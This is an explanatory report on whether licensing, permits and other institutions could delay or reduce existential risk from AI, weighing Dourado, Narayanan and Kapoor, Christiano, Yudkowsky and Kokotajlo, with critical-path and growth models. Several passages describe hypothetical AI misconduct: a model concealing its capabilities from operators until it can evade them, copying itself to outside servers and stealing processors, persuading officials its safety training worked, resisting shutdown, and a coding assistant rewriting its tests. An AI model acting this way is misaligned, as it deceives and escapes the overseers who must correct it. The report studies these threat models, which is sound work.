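# Can economic rules and human institutions slow existential risk from AI?

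## What the dispute is about

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its own future. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry from the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 of machines dominating humanity, through the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950 to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who treated it systematically from 2002 on. Much of the discussion since then has been about how capable AI systems will become and what they will try to do. A narrower dispute is about whether economic rules and human institutions can slow the risk. In modern economies, licences, permits, professional customs and organised opposition slow down most new technologies. Some writers expect them to slow AI as well, and think that this makes a catastrophe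 less likely or at least later. Others answer that a dangerous AI system might never have to operate in the parts of the economy that such rules protect.

### An essay and a reply

In January 2023 the economist Eli Dourado asked in *Heretical thoughts on AI* what would follow if AI changed everything except the economy. The economist Robert Solow had joked in 1987 that the computer age showed up everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and Dourado argued that this was still true after the internet and the smartphone. Apart from a spurt between 1995 and 2005, growth in total factor productivity (roughly, the output growth that extra labour and machinery do not explain) had been dismal.

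His explanation goes sector by sector. Land-use policy, which is a matter of local politics, drives the cost of housing in big cities. Anyone who wants to build a nuclear plant, a pipeline or a transmission line faces years of delay, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, supersonic flight over the United States had been illegal for fifty years, and the Biden administration opposed cutting the crew of a freight train by even one person. More intelligence does little to remove these obstacles. The only industry Dourado felt sure AI would disrupt was media, which needs no environmental permits and which he estimated at perhaps 2 percent of world output.

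In medicine, he thought AI could do the most good by making it cheaper to bring drugs to market, but he said the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, citing the news outlet STAT. *How Inefficient are Clinical Trials?*, an online article about trial reform, attributes the same two numbers to the experience of George Yancopoulos of Regeneron, a company that works mainly on rare and serious diseases, and he spoke of costs of "up to" $500,000. A widespread estimate for trials in general is about $40,000 per patient.

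The article still supports Dourado's larger point, but it also shows that some constraints are not laws, so repealing laws would not remove them all. In most trials, staff check every entry on every patient form against the clinic's records, which reportedly takes a quarter of the budget and catches few errors. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drugs, has discouraged this practice more than once, but companies continue it.

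Dourado's essay set off a discussion on an internet forum, where one commenter accepted most of it. The commenter agreed that there was good reason to doubt explosive economic growth, but did not think the essay made the most extreme stories of AI risk less plausible. In the commenter's scenario, an AI system could become more and more intelligent inside a research laboratory. People would underestimate it because regulation stifled its effects outside, until it escaped and pursued goals that nobody had meant it to have. On this view, which the early AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky shares, the lesson of the essay is that AI has become less likely to disrupt the economy *before* it becomes dangerous, but no less likely to become dangerous.

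The two positions are compatible. Dourado wrote about productivity and did not claim that AI would be safe. The disagreement starts when someone applies his conclusion about growth to the risk of catastrophe.

### The outcomes people fear

Definitions of existential risk vary a little. Kasirzadeh follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining it as the risk of extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive, while Bostrom's definition covers all intelligent life that originates on Earth. This report focuses on whether the loss is permanent. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be horrific, but not an existential catastrophe if the survivors recovered. It would be an existential catastrophe if humans permanently lost the ability to decide anything important, even if they lived in comfort and nobody had died in the process.

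An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that its makers did not intend. Bostrom's illustration is a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It kills humans because they might switch it off, or because it can turn their bodies into paperclips. The idea behind the example is that systems with very different final goals have the same reasons to stay switched on and acquire resources. A more ordinary case would be a coding assistant that rewrites the tests it is supposed to pass.

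Misalignment matters most in *sudden takeover*, the route that most writers have had in mind, in which AI systems quickly seize power over humans by force, hacking or deception. For example, a system might behave well through all its testing, copy itself to outside servers, and then disable communications and power grids faster than anyone can respond. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the broader term "loss of control" for cases in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control and humans have no clear way to regain it. It recommends tracking precursors such as autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown, neither of which measures how much of the economy runs on AI.

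*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a different route, in which humans lose influence step by step because the economy, the state and culture no longer need them. For example, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care what its citizens think, since it no longer depends on their work. This can happen without AI systems conspiring. Kasirzadeh's own "accumulative" hypothesis is similar but ends more abruptly, with smaller harms from AI weakening institutions over the years until a modest shock causes a collapse.

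According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both accounts, gradual scenarios share the assumption that technical progress in AI continues without interruption. If that is right, a constraint could interfere with these scenarios either by interrupting that progress or by keeping humans necessary while it continues.

*Economic takeover* is the state in which AI systems, or firms run by them, produce most output and make most economic decisions. Most companies would be like a shipping company in which software sets the routes, bargains with the suppliers' software and decides where to invest. The present economy is a long way from this. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour still receives around 60 percent of US output, as it has for over a century. Economic takeover would not necessarily be a catastrophe, because humans might still own the companies and write the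 laws, though Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such an arrangement would last. Economic takeover makes up a large part of the gradual route, but a sudden takeover could happen without it.

### Three claims that need separate arguments

People who say that institutions will "slow AI down" may mean any of the following:

1. Constraints slow AI's spread through the economy.
2. Constraints delay an AI catastrophe.
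3. Constraints lower the total probability that an AI catastrophe ever happens.

Dourado argued only that AI would spread slowly, and economists still defend that claim with formal models. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites work by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI adds about 4 percent to output by 2040, because bottlenecks, the steps that nobody can speed up or replace, limit its contribution. In that work, a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. AI researchers and company heads mostly expect much larger effects much sooner. As early as 2023, another participant in the forum discussion pointed out a gap in the sector-by-sector reasoning. Even if every industry on Dourado's list stagnated, the chip industry alone could become the main driver of faster growth by around 2040 if it grew 30 percent a year, or by around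 2030 if it grew 100 percent a year.

Suppose, though, that Dourado is right about slow spread. In some country, no hospital, court or bank may act on an AI system's output until a licensed human signs off on it, so AI does a tenth of the work it otherwise would. But a laboratory in the same country trains a new model every six months and uses each one to help build the next, and no rule applies to this. The first system capable of seizing power then arrives when it would have arrived anyway, with the same goals. The claim about slow spread is true in this country, but the claims about delay and total probability are false. The public may even be worse off in one respect, because it has seen only modest AI and so has had less warning.

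The example shows only that one claim could be true without the other. But the imaginary laboratory needs money, and customers who cannot use its products will not pay for them. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a policy paper about the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect rules on use to burden model development in this way, by deterring adoption. Slow spread would delay development somewhat if developers depend heavily on revenue from regulated industries, but only a little if investors will fund them regardless or if their best customers work in unregulated fields such as software.

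The step from delay to a lower total probability is a separate one, and a little notation helps. Write *p* for the probability that an AI catastrophe ever happens, and *G(t)* for the probability that it has happened by year *t*, given that it happens at some point. The probability of a catastrophe by year *t* is then

*p* × *G(t)*.

A claim about delay concerns *G*, whereas a claim about total probability concerns *p*. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 20 percent and *G(2040)* is one half, so the chance of a catastrophe by 2040 is 10 percent. If a constraint pushes the dates back until *G(2040)* is one quarter, the chance by 2040 drops to 5 percent. Someone who looked only at the years up to 2040 would report that the constraint had halved the risk, even though *p* is still 20 percent.

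*p* falls only if people use the extra years to reduce the risk, for example by learning to detect misalignment, or if the constraint changes what developers build. The extra years are valuable even if *p* stays the same, because everyone alive gets to live through them. *p* can also fall without any delay. For example, a duty to test models for deception might prevent some catastrophes without changing the timing of the others.

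### What a constraint acts on

Whether slow spread has further effects depends largely on which activity a constraint affects, so constraints can usefully be sorted into four kinds by activity.

Some laws and customs, called *use rules* here, limit where AI may do work in the economy. Medical licensing is a familiar example. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a broader one, House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems whose decisions could materially affect a consumer's access to a job or to services such as banking and healthcare. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to file these documents, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement.

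Other rules apply to development and internal use. A *development rule* is a law, contract or company policy that limits the training, internal use or release of AI models. Internal use means a developer's use of its own unreleased models, for instance to do AI research. As an example of a development rule, Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, with the Texas bill. SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It would have required their developers to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of mass casualties or of damage above $500 million, and to take reasonable care to avoid such harms.

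A use rule can bind developers too, as the Texas bill would have done, so the difference lies in which activity triggers the duty, not simply in who has to comply. Under a use rule, the duty applies only when somebody uses a system for a regulated task. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this is too late for misalignment and deception. Such traits are likely to arise during training, if they arise at all, and the people who later use the model have little ability to detect them. Those users may be the ones in danger, and regulating a firm's use of a system makes little sense as a way to protect the firm from being defrauded by that system. A licence for doctors or lenders also doesn't apply when a misaligned model helps its developer create new models or monitors the developer's security.

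Development rules have a weakness too, because they can fail to cover the models they are meant to regulate. The California bill used the amount of computing in training as a stand-in for danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from late 2024 that beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics, would almost certainly have fallen outside it. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose regulating the company instead of the model, with duties for any firm that spends, say, more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a law would still be a development rule, since it would cover what happens inside the laboratory.

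The third kind of constraint acts on physical inputs: chips, electric power and factories. Caputo (2025) observes that regulators can see which companies are scaling up pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by tracking the resources it consumes, though he adds that this will work less well if progress comes to depend less on pretraining. Shortages can also constrain AI development without any AI policy. Of Dourado's four sectors, energy has the obstacles that could most directly affect AI laboratories. Hospital licensing rules don't affect them directly, but a lawsuit that delays a power plant or a transmission line may also delay the data centre that was going to use the electricity. Dourado raised the energy obstacles to explain slow growth, but they could also slow training.

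The last kind governs who may own property, sign contracts and give orders. A country might require every AI agent that trades to have a registered identity and a human or company liable for its debts, or it might reserve command of its armed forces for human officers. Such rules limit the authority that AI systems can lawfully acquire, but not their capabilities. They are most relevant to gradual disempowerment, where AI gains influence through ordinary business and administration. They are less relevant to a system that takes power by hacking or force, because it would not need legal rights to do so.

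## Must an AI catastrophe pass through the economy? The arguments on both sides

A rule that keeps AI out of hospitals and banks delays a catastrophe only if the catastrophe depends in some way on AI working in such places. Some writers think it does, because power over the world lies in institutions, equipment and relationships that AI systems can gain access to only slowly. Others think a capable enough system could bypass most of these. The two camps largely agree about how long it takes to get a new technology into a hospital.

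### The case that it must, or probably will

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They argue that AI methods, applications and adoption move on different timescales, so the large economic and social effects will take decades. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, illustrates these stages with an example from law. Creating the next large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt that tool widely is diffusion. By this classification, most advances in generative AI so far count as invention.

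Each stage has its own speed limit. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference, Narayanan gave the example of factory electrification. Owners first tried replacing their steam boilers with electric generators, but this did not work. The solution, which took 40 years to develop, was to rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line and change how firms trained and hired people. Narayanan thinks the same kind of reorganisation has not really started for AI, even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI agents early.

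So far this account is about productivity and is close to Dourado's. Two further claims make it an argument about catastrophe. The first is that the effects of AI depend on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that intelligence alone does not supply it. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can do far more because they have better tools and more learning. AI is one of these tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI systems acting alone with humans who use AI, and they think the humans can stay ahead.

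The second claim, which Narayanan and Kapoor make in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which gives institutions many points at which to intervene. Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan again uses the example of clinical trials, which often require thousands of people and 10 to 15 years, and which no amount of computing in a laboratory can replace.

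The claim that risks arise at deployment depends on whether "deployment" includes a laboratory's internal use of a model. A laboratory that lets a model run experiments and manage servers has deployed it in one sense, since the model acts on real machines with real permissions, but no licensing board or customer has had any part in the decision. If internal use counts as deployment, the claim is plausible, but outside institutions have few chances to intervene. If it doesn't count, they have many chances, but the claim then assumes that nothing very dangerous can start inside the laboratory, which the other side denies.

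Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that their economic and safety arguments overlap little, and that a reader can coherently accept one set without the other. The economic case is that better capabilities will not remove the barriers to diffusion. The safety case is mainly that people can keep AI systems under control without first aligning them, which in their view "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Their case for safety does not rest on slow diffusion, so citing them to show that medical licensing protects against an AI takeover misapplies their economic argument.

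Narayanan also said in the keynote that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that it would lead automatically to superintelligence, partly because the term "recursive self-improvement" is so loose. A company might use it for an automated search through small design changes, or for replacing the creativity of the entire worldwide research community. He concludes that nothing a company does in a laboratory will put everyone out of work. That may well be right, but an AI system could seize power without first putting most people out of work.

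Milton Mueller, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, examined the existential threat from AI in a paper for the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. According to Georgia Tech, his university, he found that society shapes how far AI can go and that the right policy depends on the specific application. Mueller argues that physical limits and existing law rule out the all-powerful, fully autonomous superintelligence that much of the alarm is about. This is a good argument against omnipotence, since any real system needs electricity and hardware, which somebody can usually cut off. But a takeover requires only more power than the opposition can muster in time, and existing law doesn't help unless somebody can enforce it against the system before then.

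The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes a weaker claim, that large economic effects will probably come before decisive ones. *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military capability as the smarter AI would. Christiano predicts that world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 percent annual growth, doubling takes about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent growth a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent, so on his forecast the world would have several years of unprecedented growth before AI reached its most extreme powers.

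If Christiano is right, the most dangerous systems will arrive when AI products are already widespread and people are probably alarmed about them. But this forecast gives the order of events without showing that the later event depends on the earlier one. Licensing laws that prevented the burst of growth would delay the most intelligent systems only if their developers needed the money or experience that weaker AI would have brought them.

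### The case that it need not

Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's essay in a written exchange, commenting on it passage by passage (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He mainly expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds".

This view relies on slow institutions. Yudkowsky wrote that people can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the wait is "bureaucratic time", so an AI that designed one in an hour would change almost nothing. Similarly, AI might become able to build self-driving cars but not to put them on the roads, unless it could also manipulate bureaucrats' minds. He expected these delays to continue until some AI became capable enough to bypass bureaucracy altogether. Dourado's obstacles are therefore consistent with Yudkowsky's account.

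Yudkowsky also argued that a small gain in ability could completely change an AI system's behaviour, with no series of medium-sized incidents in between. A system that can hide only 95 percent of the meaning of its actions has a reason to do nothing suspicious, because its operators would catch it. Once it is certain it can hide everything, it has a reason to attack.

He sketched how this might happen inside a company, without involving any customers. Researchers use a model in a dozen internal experiments, some of which help to build smaller models. They set the next generation to work on improving itself, get excited by the result and give it ten times as much computing power. The system realises that it should hide its capabilities from humans. It builds a hidden version of itself elsewhere on the internet, which steals processors and runs experiments until it is superintelligent.

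Yudkowsky meant this story as a counterexample to the idea that a system with 95 percent of the final design must have a comparable share of the final effect. He stressed that he was not predicting these particular events. In his view, chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech" but far less than 10 percent of the human impact on the environment.

Christiano's essay had already argued that usefulness could jump between chimpanzees and humans because evolution was not selecting for it. People who build AI do aim for usefulness, so he expected it to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky thought this was an argument from ignorance about the shape of the curve. The argument has another difficulty, because Christiano also observed that features of a technology nobody is optimising often change rapidly. Reputable developers do not optimise their models for the ability to seize power,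 so by this reasoning that ability could jump even while commercial usefulness climbed smoothly. Christiano's expectation of steady progress still holds if the ability to seize power is mostly a sum of skills that developers do train, such as planning and programming.

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo makes a more general argument that doesn't assume a sudden leap to superintelligence. He asks when the *point of no return* will come, meaning the time after which humans can do little to prevent an AI catastrophe. It may come well before any visible disaster, for instance when a misaligned system finishes training, and it is more likely to be a period than a single day.

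Faster economic growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI capabilities, and each would follow its capabilities after some lag. Write *c* for the year in which the relevant capabilities exist and *l* for the lag. The point of no return comes before growth accelerates whenever

*c*(takeover) + *l*(takeover) < *c*(growth) + *l*(growth).

Suppose the capabilities for faster growth exist in year 3 but take 6 years to spread, so growth accelerates in year 9. The capabilities for a takeover arrive in year 5 but need only a year to take effect, so the point of no return comes in year 6. According to Kokotajlo, nobody should expect the two events to coincide without an argument that the capabilities arrive at about the same time and the lags are about equal. A use rule such as licensing widens the difference between the lags. If it adds 4 years to the spread of AI, growth accelerates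 in year 13, but the point of no return stays in year 6.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why the takeover lag might be the shorter one. AI has to be cheaper than workers to automate most jobs, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day could already be worth running as the power behind a political faction. Speeding up the world economy may require building new factories and fighting established firms, which takes years, while coups and wars are often quicker. The system may not even need a coup if it can neutralise its opponents by persuading those in charge that its safety training worked and that the critics are paranoid, which many high-status people would presumably be saying already.

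Kokotajlo's other scenarios include superpowers that hoard AI research instead of selling it, and persuasion tools that damage public reasoning so badly that humanity can no longer solve the problem. He also claims that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, while none can accelerate world growth. "Dozens" seems high, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and even the effects of a nuclear war might not be permanent. But wrecking the world economy does seem easier than doubling its growth rate. Kokotajlo does not regard any of this as conclusive, and accepts that the point of no return could also come years after growth accelerates.

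In a later comment on his own essay, Kokotajlo reported a conversation in which Christiano remained unconvinced. Christiano expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than past products, so companies could deploy them and speed up the economy in the months or years before substantially better versions existed. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his position much.

In terms of the inequality, Christiano claims that *l*(growth) is small. This is plausible for software that a customer can start using the same day, but less so for a new drug or a power station, where trials and approvals take up much of the cycle. So Christiano's reply is weakest for industries with the strictest use rules. If institutions slow AI's spread as much as Dourado expected, Kokotajlo's ordering becomes more likely.

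Some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions will not slow the spread of AI that much. Scott Alexander, one of the writers of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to them in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), which disputes six of their theses, beginning with slow diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited the supervision of medical devices and the European Union's AI Act as evidence that regulation strongly limits how quickly AI is adopted for highly consequential tasks. The AI Futures Project offers the chatbot Grok as a counterexample. Its owner released an untested update on a major social network, where Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The owner withdrew it briefly, and after it returned, millions of people continued to ask it factual questions.

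A chatbot on a social network is not a medical device, so the episode does not refute what Narayanan and Kapoor said about consequential tasks. But it shows that the average speed of adoption can mislead, because a system looking for money or access to servers needs only one careless firm that has them, even if the average firm does not trust it.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, criticises a different inference, that AI is continuous with past technologies because its impacts arrive gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor have replied to a similar reading that they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, but only recommending that AI be treated like other powerful general-purpose technologies. This is good advice only if AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter, and AI, unlike electricity, could have goals that differ from its owner's.

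### Testing the conquest analogy

Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, he writes, European powers already ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. Hernán Cortés had conquered Mexico in just two years. The industrial revolution began around 1760, and world output didn't really start to accelerate until around 1850. Kokotajlo infers that by 1700 non-Western peoples could do little to change who would dominate the world, although world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity.

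The date is open to dispute. In 1700 the Mughal empire in India and the Qing empire in China each ruled far more people than any European colonial empire. The British East India Company won control of Bengal only after 1757, and European states took most of Africa in the late nineteenth century, when industrial growth was well under way. Much of the conquest therefore came during or after the acceleration, so the analogy works better for the Americas than for the world as a whole.

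Even in Mexico, the Spaniards had help. Cortés fought alongside many thousands of indigenous allies, above all the Tlaxcalans, who had their own reasons to bring down the Aztec empire, and smallpox reached the Aztec capital before it fell. This could support Kokotajlo, since a small force with a modest advantage used other people's quarrels to grow. But the conquest also depended on many human helpers, and an AI system might or might not find as many.

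The more serious problem is that colonial conquest did pass through the economy. Merchants and investors paid for ships and expected returns, and trading companies conquered territory. Kokotajlo himself recommends *1493*, a history of how quickly colonialism reshaped the world economy. World output stayed on trend, but who owned it and where it was traded changed enormously. The precedent therefore supports the claim that power can shift before growth accelerates, but not the stronger claim that power can shift without economic activity.

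In 1518, an Aztec official would have learned nothing useful about the coming Spanish invasion from perfect statistics on world output, but news of foreign ships and weapons would have been very useful. By analogy, an AI system seeking power could be constrained by rules on who may own property, hire people or command soldiers, even if economic growth never accelerates.

Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the comparison. It has no obvious counterpart to a failure of alignment, and he accepts that other historical cases might fit better. A single historical episode can show that an order of events is possible, but not how likely it is.

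### A critical-path test

Much of this dispute is about whether the critical path to an AI catastrophe runs through the economy. A critical path is the chain of steps that fixes a project's completion date. On a building site, the roof has to wait for the walls and the walls for the foundations, but a late delivery of garden furniture doesn't delay the roof. A catastrophe may have several possible routes, and the fastest open one determines the earliest date it could happen. A rule therefore delays that date only if it slows a step that the fastest open route needs.

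Write *T*(A) and *T*(B) for the total time that the steps of routes A and B take. The earliest date is

*T* = min(*T*(A), *T*(B)).

In an invented example, a catastrophe could arrive by two routes. Route A takes 2 years: a laboratory trains a model that helps to build its successors, and one of these escapes and seizes power. Route B takes 6 years: firms hand over more and more work and decisions to AI, until humans have lost control. Legislators then pass a rule on how AI may be used, which adds 5 years to route B. Route B now takes 11 years, but the earliest possible catastrophe is still 2 years away, because route A does not pass through the parts of the economy that the rule protects.

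Suppose something else closes route A, such as strict limits on internal use or security that reliably prevents escape. The earliest date is then 6 years away without the use rule and 11 years away with it, so the rule delays that date by 5 years, whereas it had no effect while route A was open.

The table adds a case in which a development rule slows route A by 10 years without closing it.

| Constraints | Route A (years) | Route B (years) | Earliest date (years) |
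|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Use rule only | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Route A closed | closed | 6 | 6 |
| Route A closed, with use rule | closed | 11 | 11 |
| Development rule only | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Development rule and use rule | 12 | 11 | 11 |

The development rule slows route A by 10 years but delays the earliest date by only 4, because route B then becomes the fastest. With both rules in force, the delay is 9 years, more than the sum of their separate effects. On these numbers, people who favour either use rules or development rules have a reason to want the other kind as well, though the two groups often argue as if they had to choose.

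Real routes share some of their steps. Both A and B need chips and electricity, so a shortage that delayed every laboratory by a year would lengthen them from 2 and 6 years to 3 and 7. A use rule can also delay route A if it deprives the laboratory of something it needs, perhaps revenue or experience. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan says that the period of learning from the internet is over and that AI now has to learn by doing. Adoption then limits the pace of further innovation, as it did with self-driving cars, which took decades. If this holds for all important skills, route A also runs through the economy, because a laboratory cannot teach its models enough by itself.

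It probably does not hold for all of them. A laboratory can practise programming and parts of AI research on its own computers and check the results automatically, and Narayanan expects AI to be best at tasks whose results are easy to verify. Programming and those parts of AI research are also the skills that route A uses most. The use rule could even shorten route A if developers who cannot sell to hospitals move staff and computing into automating AI research.

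The writers discussed above disagree mainly about the first number in the table. Narayanan, Kapoor and Mueller doubt that route A is possible. Christiano expects much of route B's economic change to come before anything like route A's outcome. Yudkowsky thinks route A is possible and could be very quick.

Someone who is unsure whether route A is open can still estimate how much delay the use rule would add. With a 70 percent chance that route A is open and takes 2 years, and a 30 percent chance that it is closed, the expected delay is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 years. With the chances reversed, it is 3.5 years. But both figures are averages, and the rule adds no delay if route A is open, which is when a catastrophe could come soonest. The figures also concern only the earliest possible date, so they don't show whether the delay makes a catastrophe less likely in the end.

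### Facts that would decide the matter

The length of route A depends most on whether a takeover needs robots, factories and many human helpers. If it needs millions of robots, somebody has to build them, power them and get permission to use them. Dourado's permits and lawsuits would then be obstacles on route A as well as on route B. Yudkowsky assumes that a takeover does not need robots, factories or many human helpers, because he expects a superintelligent system to design microscopic machinery that works without existing industry. Nobody has built such machinery, and his argument for a sudden end is much weaker without it or some substitute, such as an engineered disease.

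The physical limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe count against such leaps, though perhaps less than their main example, clinical trials, suggests. Trials take many years because a company has to show that a drug is safe and works in a wide range of patients. Someone who wants to cause harm does not need that proof, but would still have to run experiments, some of which would fail. It is unclear how much of this work a better model could replace.

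Human helpers could replace robots. In several of Kokotajlo's scenarios, people do all the physical work, either because the AI system persuades them or because they already agree with its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Researchers can test this prediction, but even if it is correct, it rules out only some of the ways an AI system could get human help. An AI system with money can pay people, and officials who already think that the safety critics are paranoid do not have to be persuaded.

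A need for human workers would also protect against extinction better than against loss of control. An AI system that relied on engineers to run its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive and working, but not to let them decide anything. The engineers could strike, but they would have to know what was happening and act together before the system found replacements.

We also need to know whether slow adoption gives warning or hides the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to prove themselves in less important settings before anyone trusts them in critical ones. A system that took its instructions far too literally, like Bostrom's paperclip maker, would fail these early tests, and slow adoption allows more of them before the stakes become high. But the systems in Yudkowsky's concealment argument know when to behave well, so they would pass. Ordinary use is therefore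 likely to expose clumsy systems but much less likely to expose deceptive ones, whatever the speed of adoption.

Kokotajlo lists "warning shots", smaller failures that people can learn from, among the things that matter more than growth. A use rule could make them more or less common. If AI treats fewer patients, it makes fewer visible mistakes in hospitals. But if the rule also slows the laboratories, people have more time to study each failure before a more capable system arrives.

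A warning is useful only if people respond to it. Christiano expected that people would probably be "freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI emerged. Yudkowsky replied that the public was alarmed during the Covid pandemic, but the US drug regulator still worked slowly, and rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. The users who went back to Grok are a smaller example of a weak response to a warning. The effect of a response also depends on which rule people change. If a frightening incident leads only to stricter licences for AI in hospitals, route A still takes 2 years.

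## Growth models: how a few restricted tasks hold back a whole economy

Licensing rules could greatly affect how fast the economy grows, even if they do nothing to delay a takeover that begins inside a laboratory. Growth models make Dourado's sector-by-sector argument more exact by showing how restricting a fifth of all work could hold back the other four fifths. They also show that the same restriction could hardly matter if people can easily do without the restricted work.

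### Growth when machines can replace all labour

Labour is unusual among inputs to production because investment can't increase it much. A profitable firm can buy a second machine but not a second copy of its best engineer. If AI could do everything a worker does, firms could spend their profits on AI workers, whose output would pay for more AI workers.

New ideas strengthen this effect, since any number of factories can use the same improved engine design. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, write output as

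*Y* = *A* × *K^β*,

where *A* is the level of technology, *K* is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and *β* is the percentage by which output rises when *K* rises by 1 percent. Write *r* for the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent. Growth keeps accelerating if *r* + *β* is greater than 1. One estimate for the United States puts *r* at only about 0.32, because ideas are getting harder to find, but *β* then has to be only slightly above 0.68. If twice as many machines produce twice as much with the same technology, *β* is 1.

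When growth accelerates, each doubling of output takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 20 years and each later one takes half as long as the last, output becomes infinite within 40 years. No real economy could do that, but growth could speed up a great deal before it reached physical limits. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when world output rises by more than 30 percent in a year, roughly ten times the usual rate.

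They find that this could happen even without new ideas, provided that AI workers are cheap. They estimate that a savings rate of 20 percent would be enough if each AI worker cost $15,000. They base that cost on the assumption that matching a human brain takes 10^15 computing operations per second. If it takes ten times as many, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 hardware prices.

Aghion, Jones and Jones distinguish two kinds of growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If machines perform every task in producing goods, and technology continues to improve, the growth rate keeps rising but never becomes infinite. If machines also perform every task in research, output becomes infinite by a definite date, as long as past discoveries make new ones easier. They note evidence that discoveries have become harder on average, which makes the second outcome less likely.

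### When some tasks stay human

The prediction can fail if humans still do some necessary tasks. Whether it fails depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. Bus and train rides have a high elasticity because a commuter can take either. Bicycle frames and wheels have an elasticity of almost zero because extra frames are useless without wheels. The scarcest tasks limit total output when the elasticity is below 1, but an abundance of other tasks can make up for the scarce ones when it is above 1.

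Suppose that tasks with a weight of 20 percent in the economy are closed to AI, perhaps because the law reserves them for licensed humans. AI multiplies productivity in all other tasks by *m*. If the elasticity is 0.5, output relative to its starting level is

1 / (0.8/*m* + 0.2).

As *m* grows, the first term in the denominator shrinks towards zero, but the second stays at 0.2, so output can never exceed 5 times the original. It is 3.6 times the original at *m* = 10 and 4.8 times at *m* = 100. For other elasticities *σ*, the formula is (0.8*m^ρ* + 0.2)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*.

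| Elasticity | Output at *m* = 10 | Output at *m* = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 5.1 | 15 | 43 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 67 | none |

With an elasticity of 2, the restriction hardly matters. The economy loses a third of the hundredfold increase it could have had, but output continues to grow as AI improves.

The economist William Baumol described this mechanism, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. A haircut takes a barber about as long as it did decades ago, while factories make televisions far faster. Barbers' wages still have to keep up with factory wages, or nobody would become a barber, so haircuts become expensive relative to televisions. Activities that improve slowly therefore take up a growing share of spending. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, the closed tasks account for 20 percent of spending at first, 71 percent at *m* = 10 and 96 percent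 at *m* = 100.

Aghion and colleagues built this mechanism into a model of automation. They found that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year, so that humans eventually do almost nothing. Growth nevertheless settles at a steady rate, and workers still receive about two thirds of all income. At an elasticity of exactly 1, however, growth can explode without full automation. Half of the tasks in production and half of those in research can be enough, if the other parameters are favourable. (Philip Trammell later found a wrong step in the published proof and supplied a correct one.)

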